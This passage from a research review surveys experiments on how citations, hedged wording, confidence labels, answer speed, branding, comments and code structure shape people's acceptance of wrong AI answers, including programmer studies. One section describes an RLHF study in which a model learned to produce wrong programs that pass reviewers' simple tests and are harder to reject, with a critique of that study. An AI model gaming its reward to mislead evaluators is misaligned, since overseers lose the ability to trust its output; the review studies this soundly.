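In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues mainly tested how noticing a citation affects trust, rather than the effect of looking at its address or reading the linked page. Their 303 online participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in the replies on a scale from 1 to 10. The replies came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations were bare numerals that showed a web address when the mouse moved over them. For about half of the people with citations, the addresses were the top Google results for the text of the answer. For the rest, a program picked addresses at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

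People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. They looked at a citation's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). They had less trust in the answers they checked, but they chose which ones to check, so they may have doubted those answers beforehand.

The abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers that people had checked. Average trust in those answers was 7.55 with random citations and 7.73 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all answers, people trusted those with random citations less than those with relevant ones, even though the two kinds looked identical to anyone who didn't hover over them. People who found one irrelevant citation may have distrusted the answers that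 followed, or the groups may have differed from the start. The main test also overstates the statistical significance of its results, because it treats about 3,040 ratings as independent when they came from 303 people.

Ding and colleagues found greater trust, but they did not score the answers as right or wrong, so their experiment does not show whether people accepted more errors. Participants could ask about anything, and the paper classifies their questions only as political, factual or complex, so it is unclear how many were technical.

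Interviews gave similar results. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the students trust the answers more but didn't make them feel a need to check those answers. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

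People may also overstate how much they check. For *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran an experiment on medical questions. They recorded clicks on the links in AI answers and asked participants what they had based their own answers on. Participants opened a link for about a third of the questions, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

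The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues is still the best evidence that citations help people reject errors. In that experiment, links to accurate pages made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But none of these experiments randomly assigned people to open a link, so the benefit of reading the page is harder to estimate than the effect of seeing the citation.

### Which questions make sources matter

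Łajewska and Balog conclude that naming sources increases trust on factual and technical questions and that people largely ignore sources on matters of opinion. Participants compared two responses to the same question and said which they trusted more, first without and then with information about where each came from. The better response drew on relevant passages, while the other used poor passages or the model's memory alone.

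The extra information changed 69 of 300 judgements from favouring the weaker response to favouring the better one. A list of source passages produced 23 of these changes, and links from individual statements to passages produced 27, so the counts do not support the paper's statement that source lists had the strongest effect. The contrast between factual and subjective questions comes from written comments, in which one participant complained that numbers without citations could not be verified and others said that subjective questions needed no sources.

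Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 judgements. In place of a source list, the weaker response had a plain statement that it had no traceable origin, which probably puts people off more than a missing link would. The experiment also compared well-supported responses with poorly supported ones, not right answers with wrong ones. A developer asking about `requests.get` plausibly cares more about sources than someone asking for the best Marvel film, but this study is weak evidence for that.

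### How often AI citations support the claim

Opening a citation helps a reader only if the cited page is relevant to the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten LLMs with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to programming. They retrieved the cited pages and used another LLM to compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed this comparison. In most failures, the page did not contain the claim at all.

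The failure rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models and depended much more on the model than on the type of question, so programming questions are probably no exception. The scoring agreed well with human judges on a sample. But the team could retrieve pages for only 63% of the citations, and forums were especially likely to block them. Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because forums are often unsuitable sources. That is a reason to think they undercounted unsuitable sources, but not to think that models misreport forums more often than other pages.

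Citing official institutions often did not guarantee that a model's citations supported its sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, yet 42.3% of all its citations failed to support the sentence they were attached to. A Claude Haiku model had the lowest failure rate, 12.3%, but relied much more on blogs.

Readers who checked only the address would catch most of Ding's random citations but few of these failures. If the retry answer linked to the real Requests manual, a developer who hovered over the link would see the address they expected. They would have to read the entry for `requests.get` to find that it lists no `max_retries` parameter, and the entry for the lower-level object that has one might still mislead them.

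As with polish, the mere presence of a citation says little when nearly every answer has one. The ten models cited at least one page in 92.8% of their responses. Suppose that 60% of the responses were right. Even if every response without a citation were wrong, those with citations would be right only 65% of the time. (The failure rate does not measure wrong answers, since a claim can be true even though the cited page doesn't support it.)

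### Citations compared with displayed code

When an LLM analyses data, the best evidence for a claim may be the calculation behind it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing that calculation, using claims about visitors to an online shop. One group saw the Python code and its printed output. Another saw panels, which the paper calls citations, that described the steps in plain terms, such as selecting visitors from South Africa and counting those who put something in their cart. A third group saw only the claims.

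Each of the two experiments had 90 participants, all with work related to data analysis. They rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). In the second experiment, four of the claims were wrong:

| Shown with the claim | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
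| Steps of the calculation, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The last row overstates the value of citations, because the panels marked the errors in red and the code did not. Participants with panels could reject the wrong claims just by believing the red marks. The design suits a fact-checking tool that has already found the errors, but a chatbot that has not detected its own mistake could not mark it. The red marks are more like factuality indicators, which researchers have tested as a design change, than ordinary citations.

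The result for code is more useful, since nobody pointed out the errors. Code raised ratings of right claims and lowered ratings of wrong ones, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. People could spot some errors without reading the code, such as a claim of "over 2,000 times higher" where the printed output was 1,844. Other errors came from code that missed a step, such as code that failed to select only visitors aged 45 to 70. The published average combines both kinds, so it doesn't show whether people caught the errors in the code.

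In the first experiment, every claim was correct. Ratings averaged 2.55 with panels, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. Without the second experiment, the higher ratings with panels or code could have been simple persuasion.

The content was at least partly technical, but Law and colleagues measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not what they did with them. Their result also doesn't extend to every code block. The code in the experiment had been run and had produced the figures in the claims. Nobody has run the code suggested in the retry answer, so it provides no evidence for the sentence above it, even though it looks similar on the screen.

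### Stated confidence

People are more likely to seek advice from someone they think is expert or confident. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites several studies of this, but says it is unclear how confidence affects reliance on generative AI. A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues tested part of this question by varying how sure an AI sounded.

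In the experiment, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. They could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional search engine's answers, which the team had adapted from Copilot's real ones. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A program chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

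First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, to 77.6% and 67.9%, but these changes were not statistically significant. Because the questions had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures also give the share of right and wrong AI answers that people accepted:

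| Group | Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | All | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person hedges | All | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| First-person hedges | Without a hedge | 92.9% | 56.4% | 36.5 |
| First-person hedges | With a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal hedges | All | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| Impersonal hedges | Without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
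| Impersonal hedges | With a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

(The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the rows for all answers are not exact averages of the rows below them.)

People who saw first-person hedges accepted wrong answers 15 percentage points less often than people who saw no hedges, and they accepted right answers no less often. The hedges probably had this effect by prompting people to look things up, since they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. In an experiment that kept people from using other sources, the same hedges might have lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

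In the table, the two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of its answer by 12 points if the answer was right and 15 if it was wrong. A first-person hedge had a smaller effect on its own answer, but participants who saw first-person hedges were more sceptical of wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system, while "it's unclear" made them think the question was hard. Participants' explanations fit this. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% put the uncertainty down to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. This split was an exploratory analysis, though, and the differences between individual rows are uncertain.

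Hedging did not remove over-reliance. People who saw hedged answers still gave the AI's wrong answer more often than people without AI, who gave it 35.3% of the time and had the highest overall accuracy, 74.2%. That ranking depends on the AI being wrong half the time, and a more accurate one could easily reverse it. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), although they did not detectably change how trustworthy people said it was. A company that adopted first-person hedges, the wording that best protected people from errors, could therefore lose users.

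In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 participants record an answer to each of 20 logic puzzles and then see advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right for ten puzzles. When it was wrong, the high-confidence label made people give up more of their correct answers, roughly a third compared with an eighth for the low-confidence label. The odds of giving up a correct answer rather than keeping it were 0.46 with high-confidence advice and 0.14 with low-confidence advice.

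Low-confidence labels also did harm, by making people more likely to reject correct advice. Among people who had started with a wrong answer, the corresponding ratio for rejecting correct advice was 5.96 with a low-confidence label and 0.53 with a high-confidence label. The labels therefore seem to have changed acceptance of right and wrong advice in the same direction, as the confidence heuristic predicts.

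One weakness of the study is that everybody saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some wrong answers may have been tempting for reasons unrelated to the label. The results for medium confidence suggest this. The ratio for giving up right answers was 0.07, lower than for low confidence, but if the labels alone were responsible, medium should have fallen between the other two. Showing each puzzle with different labels to different people would separate the effect of the label from that of the puzzle.

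The medical questions and logic puzzles were difficult, but neither involved software. A developer can run code and find an invented parameter regardless of the answer's tone.

These results may not carry over to other languages. Kim's participants were in the United States and read English, while the confidence labels in the study by Fregosi and colleagues were Italian phrases. Both teams expect that people from different cultures may interpret expressions of confidence differently, but neither compared languages. Translated literally, "I would guess" could sound more doubtful in some languages and merely polite in others. A company that tests a hedge in English would also need to test its translations, with right and wrong answers in each language.

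### Answer speed

An answer can also seem confident because it arrives quickly. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 participants watched a robot and another person decide which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern. After each choice, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how confident the robot or person had been. Faster choices seemed more confident, and speed affected judgements of the robot more than judgements of the person. The effect of speed appeared again when 59 people watched choices about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population.

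People tend to answer quickly when they are sure, so it is sensible to treat a person's speed as a sign of confidence. A chatbot's speed also depends on things like server load, the length of the answer and whether the company has switched on extended reasoning. A quick "No, retries are built in" may therefore sound surer than the same sentence after a pause, for reasons unrelated to Requests.

Colombatto and Fleming did not test whether speed makes people accept more wrong answers. Another of their experiments measured whether people took advice, but not how speed affected this. None of the seven experiments used technical content, and no choice in the population quiz took longer than 12 seconds. When a chatbot displays its reasoning for a minute before answering, users might take the delay as a sign of care instead of doubt.

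### Organisations' names and expert labels

Many people now use LLMs through assistants from an airline, hospital, employer or software company. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to wrong answers from such assistants. None of the 18 studies it compares changed the organisation's name while keeping the answer the same. The review calls the effect of branding on users' judgement "understudied", and so does not estimate whether a familiar name makes people accept more wrong answers, more right ones or both.

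There are reasons to expect a respected name or institution to have some effect. Participants in Oppenheimer's experiment rated an author as more intelligent when told he was Descartes, and the health experts in the Stanford study ranked the National Institutes of Health first. Blanchard and colleagues argue that an organisation that promotes its assistant as reliable or vetted invites people to treat the answers as checked. They also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible. The case shows why a customer might reasonably believe an official assistant, but one case can't show that the customer would have doubted the same answer from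 an unbranded chatbot.

A source's name can also be real evidence that its answers are accurate. If the maintainers of the Python library Requests ran an assistant that searched their manual, its answers about `requests.get` would probably be more accurate than a general chatbot's, and developers would be right to trust it more. To test whether the name itself misleads people, an experimenter would have to show the same answers, some right and some wrong, under the maintainers' name and under an unfamiliar one.

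The review contains no direct test of expert titles either. It includes an experiment by Kaate and colleagues in which AI-generated personas invented answers to questions they had no data on. The researchers varied whether a persona mentioned the lack of data, not what title it had. In another experiment, Pak and colleagues varied how polite a quiz assistant was and concluded that politeness made people less susceptible to its false answers. Neither result shows how people would respond to a chatbot that introduced itself as a senior engineer.

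Colombatto and Fleming ran the closest test of a label in these studies by describing the source of a choice as either a machine or a person. In the first experiment, people rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7, although the two performed identically. In the advice experiment, 52 people made a visual choice and could change it after seeing another choice. They switched more often when the disagreeing advice came from a "computer algorithm" than when it came from "another participant", although both were equally accurate. That comparison combines right and wrong advice, so it shows that people accepted the algorithm's advice more often, but not that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

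A source's record can have a similar effect even when it no longer reflects how accurate the source is. In the last experiment, 57 people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both right 65% of the time and stopped showing whether each choice was correct. Participants still thought the algorithm with the better record was more confident.

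## Experiments in which programmers judge AI answers and code

Programmers can check an AI answer by tracing the code, running it or writing a test for it. Few people can check a medical or trivia answer as quickly and conclusively. Experiments with programmers therefore show how often people accept wrong answers even when they have good ways to catch them. The names, comments and structure of code can also make an answer seem credible, as can the prose around it.

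### Judging assertions

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. LLMs can write assertions about what a function returns, so that a developer can review one line instead of the whole function. This saves effort only if the developer can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

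One of their examples concerns `has_close_elements`, a function that takes a list of numbers and a limit. It should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the limit. An LLM wrote this assertion about the result (two variables have new names here):

```python
assert not result or any(
    abs(j - i) < limit
    for i in numbers for j in numbers if i != j)
```

In words, either the result is False, or the list contains two different numbers, `i` and `j`, that are closer together than the limit. The condition `i != j` rules out two separate entries that are equal, because `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. It looks like a sensible precaution because it also prevents comparing a number with itself.

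For the list [1, 5, 5] and a limit of 0.5, the function should return True because the two fives are zero apart. The assertion skips that pair and finds only 1 and 5, which are 4 apart, so it stops the program with an error even though the function was right. Comparing positions instead of values would fix this. The assertion also checks nothing when the result is False, so a broken function that always returned False would pass.

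Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were correct. There were 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, and participants saw one of the two along with the function and its description. They were right about 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. For one function, `has_close_elements`, they recognised the incorrect assertion 17.6% of the time.

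Participants did somewhat better than guessing. They accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones. If they had been just as inclined to accept but unable to tell the two apart, they would have accepted about 62% of each and caught only 38% of the errors, instead of 49%. Their low accuracy on incorrect assertions therefore comes partly from a general tendency to accept assertions.

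The paper suggests two possible reasons for this tendency. People may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or finding a fault in a logical statement may be harder than confirming that it is sound. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons because it included no human-written assertions for comparison. The second could apply even without special trust in AI, since a reader who looks for an error and misses it will normally accept the assertion.

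Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both, and it was also about 4 for both correct and incorrect assertions. Time spent was a better indicator of accuracy, since participants who rejected an incorrect assertion had spent 123 seconds on it on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or LLMs did not detectably predict accuracy.

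Participants did not always lean towards accepting assertions. For the function `match_parens`, they recognised the incorrect assertion as incorrect 82.4% of the time, but the correct one as correct only 18.2% of the time. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so figures for single functions are rough, but they suggest that how a line is written strongly affects whether people accept it.

### How programmers read the assertions

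Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the description or comment first and then looked to the code to confirm what they expected. Kaufman and colleagues identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

- **Comparing clauses:** matching each part of the assertion to a part of the function or its description.
- **Walking through the logic:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
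- **Positive examples:** trying an input for which the assertion would pass.
- **Negative examples:** trying an input for which the assertion would fail.
- **Intuition:** deciding that the assertion seemed right or wrong without a systematic check.

Comparing the description with the assertion clause by clause works well when an error leaves something out. One participant rejected an assertion because it was "entirely missing the integer criterion". The method works less well for `has_close_elements`, where the mistake is in what `i` and `j` stand for and every part of the description still has a counterpart in the assertion. "Any two numbers" appears to match `any` and `i != j`, and "closer" matches the comparison with the limit.

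A negative example such as [1, 5, 5] would expose the mistake. But participants mostly used negative examples to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they often didn't try one on an assertion they didn't suspect. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they used intuition, compared with 4 of the other 38. They may have turned to intuition when an assertion was hard, so this doesn't prove that intuition caused the errors.

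### Comments on the assertions

The experiment was originally designed to test comments. Some assertions had no comment, and others had one of four kinds. An exact comment matched the assertion, an over-specified one added a requirement, an under-specified one left a requirement out, and an incorrect one did both. For example, one assertion required a sorted list of the unique elements that two other lists shared. Its under-specified comment left out only the requirement that the elements be unique.

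Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. An exact comment on a wrong assertion describes the wrong requirement, so the reader still has to compare it with what the function should do. Participants probably read the comments, since they took 10 to 20 seconds longer when there was one.

Participants were less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037) and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). The paper's abstract attributes these effects to "low-quality explanations" in general, but the results show them only for under-specified comments. The effect on accuracy is tentative because the team compared several kinds of comment and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The rise in confidence is better supported. A comment that leaves out the difficult part may make an assertion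 seem easier to understand than it is.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured how much programmers adopted code from GPT-4 when it did or didn't include comments. The 173 participants first tried to solve a JavaScript problem alone. They then saw GPT-4's solution, with or without comments, and could revise their own code. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the lines of the final code matched GPT-4's, ignoring comments.

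Comments raised this similarity by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.027), and the effect was no smaller among people with more expertise. Li and colleagues suggest that comments help novices understand the code and that experts take them as a sign of quality. The evidence is fairly weak because GPT-4 generated the commented and uncommented solutions separately, so the code itself may also have differed.

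All the solutions in Li and colleagues' experiment were correct, so adopting more of them was a good decision. The experiment doesn't show whether comments would also make people adopt more wrong code. Comments had no general effect on accuracy in Kaufman's experiment, which included wrong assertions, but participants there judged a single line and had no solution of their own to replace.

### Stack Overflow questions and the ChatGPT of 2023

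Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied complete answers, with prose and code together. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked the replies sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. Of the incorrect answers, 54% misunderstood the question or a concept in it, 36% stated something false and 28% contained faulty code. (An answer could have several kinds of error.)

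The team then asked 12 programmers, all but one of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human ones. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the questions on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about them.

Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though they had a second answer to compare. Everyone tested code from at least one answer, so carelessness alone does not explain the missed errors. They missed errors most often when checking required running the code in a full development environment or reading long documentation.

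When asked why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read answers had convinced them. Six mentioned their lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. With so few people, only a very strong relationship would have been significant.

These explanations may be honest but mistaken. Five participants also said that format or "look and feel", such as highlighting and colours, influenced which answer they preferred, but the researchers had displayed both answers in the same font, text size and code style. ChatGPT's answers could still be organised differently, and one participant recognised them by their "header, body, summary format". Nobody saw the same wrong answer in a plainer style, so the study can't show how many errors people missed because of the style.

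Participants in the same study preferred ChatGPT's answer about a third of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That figure sounds worse than it is, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, and choosing among them without regard to correctness would give about 63%. Overall, participants rated the human answers as clearly more correct (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5).

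The 52% error rate comes from a model several generations old. Some of its mistakes were crude, such as a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10. Current models rarely write code like that, and coding assistants can often run their code before presenting it. Leith and Cipollone's team more recently measured lower error rates, but they used different tasks and definitions of an error, so the results don't show exactly how much models have improved.

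The 39% figure is also hard to apply to current models, because it depends on how easy GPT-3.5's errors were to notice as well as on how people read.

### Insecure code and confidence

Security flaws are hard to judge because insecure code often works. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, programming tasks such as encrypting a message and restricting a program to files in one folder. They randomly assigned 33 people to have access to an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

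The people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often in four of the five tasks the team analysed. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Kaufman's experiment found a similar gap between confidence and correctness, but this study also had a comparison group without AI.

Later work has not consistently reproduced the difference in security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), reports the largest of these experiments and summarises a smaller one by Asare and colleagues. *Lost at C*, by Sandoval and colleagues (2022), appeared shortly before Perry's paper.

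| Study | Participants | Assistant | Security of code with the assistant, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost at C* | 58 students | Codex (smaller version) | Rate of critical bugs at most 10% higher |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex (larger version) | Less secure in four of five tasks |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | GitHub Copilot | More secure on a harder problem, no effect on an easier one |
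| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly freelance or company developers | Gemini, free or paid | No significant difference |

The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *Lost at C* and Asare's study used only the programming language C, and Perry and colleagues found mixed effects on their one C task. The assistants also differed, and better models may suggest fewer insecure solutions.

Jost and colleagues asked participants to build part of a website with user accounts and scored it for five common vulnerabilities. They chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 people who had used the wrong tools, which weakens the random assignment. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code whether or not they had Gemini. Participants did not trust the paid version significantly more than the free one, so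 price, at least, does not seem to be a strong credibility cue for developers.

There is more evidence for the overconfidence than for the loss of security, but people who don't use AI are overconfident too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced a fully secure solution to either of two tasks, with or without AI. Most were still confident, even though they knew the researchers would assess security. On one task, three people without AI and one with it said their solution was insecure. On the other, five people without AI and two with it said so. Fewer people using AI reported insecure solutions, which is consistent with Perry's result, but the counts are too small to show that the assistant made people more confident.

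Many developers don't think about security unless something reminds them to. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers, most of whom said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. None mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems without a hint. Acar's participants behaved much the same way with Stack Overflow, so the habit is older than AI assistants.

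None of these experiments varied how the assistant presented its code. Perry's participants may have felt their code was secure because it looked professional, because it ran, or because they assumed the assistant knew about security. The closest evidence on presentation is a study by Oh and colleagues, summarised in Jost's paper, in which developers trusted tools that complete code as they type more than tools that generate it from a request. Completion tools put their suggestions in the developer's own file, where they may look like a continuation of the developer's work. These tools also usually suggest less code at a time, which is a good reason to worry less about it.

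### Training that made wrong programs harder to reject

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters miss errors, the training may also reward wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems.

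In the programming part, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. A small model had written some of the programs before the training and others after it, and the students didn't know which were which. They approved 14 percentage points more of the later programs than of the earlier ones, although the model had barely become more accurate. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students, but the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

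Wen and colleagues simulated human feedback during this training instead of having people rate the programs. They had noticed that people usually tried about two simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students agreed with one another.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that a student thought of, and they contained fewer of the obvious slips that students looked for first. They were also less readable, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named functions for parts of the job). In one example, the earlier program put its main decision in a function called `check`, where students could easily find the mistake. The later program used nested loops and conditions instead. It passed all the students' tests but 26.8% of the full set,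 compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

Students in this experiment found the untidy programs harder to reject, apparently because they gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. This complicates the idea that tidy code is misleading. It also contradicts fluency theory, which predicts that text that is harder to read should seem less true. But the training changed the errors as well as the readability, so the experiment doesn't show how much the untidiness contributed.

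Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. In the reading-comprehension part, the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward persuasive arguments without being able to check whether they were true.

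Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this training with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. They did not repeat the part with human judges, so they have not shown how persuasive the retrained model's wrong answers would be.

The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would explain some of the lost readability. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result, but they did not rerun the experiment. In a reply published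 with the critique, Wen's team argues that the set-up is realistic because many companies also shorten their training inputs and human raters rarely have time to check long documents.

The increase from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore still a valid measurement of what ten students accepted, but it is poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It also shows that passing a few simple tests is weak evidence of correctness when training has rewarded a model for passing such tests.

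### Names, comments and structure

Running code exposes only some misleading cues. It exposes an invented parameter, such as `max_retries` in a call to `requests.get`, but comments and the names developers choose for their own functions don't affect how the code runs. If an LLM wrote a function called `get_with_retries` that called `requests.get` only once, it would run normally until a connection failed, and anyone reading the rest of the program would assume from the name that it retried. Prose around the code can mislead in the same way, but a developer may never copy it into the project. The name and comments stay in the file, where they can mislead the next person.

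Researchers have tested these cues unevenly. Li and colleagues varied whether code had comments, and Kaufman and colleagues also varied whether the comments were accurate. Structure changed in Wen's experiment, but only as a by-product of training. None of the experiments described here varied names, or the tone or layout of the prose around wrong code.

Names in code would be a good place to start, because changing them need not change what the program does, whereas rewording prose tends to change its claims. Programmers conventionally use `i` and `j` for positions in a list, which may be why `i != j` looks harmless in `has_close_elements`. Renaming them `x` and `y` would leave the error in place but might make it easier to see that the line compares values.

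*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) had reviewers compare pairs of security fixes and alternated which fix was labeled as human-written, so that the label was not tied to one position or one model.

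## Experiments in which people give up a correct answer

Most of the programmers who judged AI-written code did not first give their own answer, so when they accepted a wrong assertion, it is unclear whether they had held a correct view or no view at all. Other experiments, mostly using quiz questions and puzzles, recorded what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. People gave up correct answers at rates from under 2% to 96%, and much of that range arises because the researchers counted different cases.

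### What a group comparison can show

Experimenters can directly observe a person switching from a correct answer to a wrong one only if they record the person's answer before showing the AI's. Asking afterwards is unreliable because the AI's answer may change what the person remembers thinking.

Without first answers, the experimenter can still compare two randomly assigned groups, one of which never sees the AI. Suppose 70 of 100 developers correctly say that the retry loop is necessary when they answer on their own, and 50 of 100 do so after seeing the wrong reply about Requests. On balance, the reply cost 20 correct answers. More than 20 people may have lost one, because a wrong reply can also prompt a developer who was mistaken to look the function up. The comparison therefore gives a minimum:

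**smallest share of correct answers lost = (A − B) / A**

A is the share of people who are right without AI, and B is the share who are right with wrong AI advice. In this example the minimum is 20/70, or 29%. This differs from a harmful switch rate because it also counts people who would have worked out the right answer alone but asked the AI before trying, and so had no answer to give up.

### Expert quiz teams

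Gor and colleagues recorded first answers in two quiz tournaments. The 23 players, several of whom had appeared on national game shows, formed nine teams and competed for gift cards worth up to $150. Each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16, which other people had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the part of the game that produced the 1,440 decisions, the team first agreed on an answer. It then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and settled on a final answer. One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One agent agreed and the other said carbon with 93% confidence, but the team kept its answer.

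The agents helped a great deal overall. Teams started with the right answer 42.8% of the time and finished with it 81.7% of the time. They gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The published breakdown shows how much this figure depends on the denominator (the counts in the third column come from the percentages):

| Cases in which the team was right first | Number | Right answers given up | Share |
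|---|---|---|---|
| All | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| The two agents agreed with each other | 421 | 0 | 0.0% |
| The two agents disagreed | 245 | 11 | 4.5% |
| At least one agent backed the team | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Neither agent backed the team | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

In at least 359 of the 666 cases, both agents gave the team's own correct answer, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The 12.9% figure is the closest to a harmful switch rate, because neither agent supported the right answer, but it is based on only eight mistakes. The counts also contain an error, because the same breakdown lists 998 cases in which the team's first answer was wrong, and 998 and 666 add up to more than 1,440.

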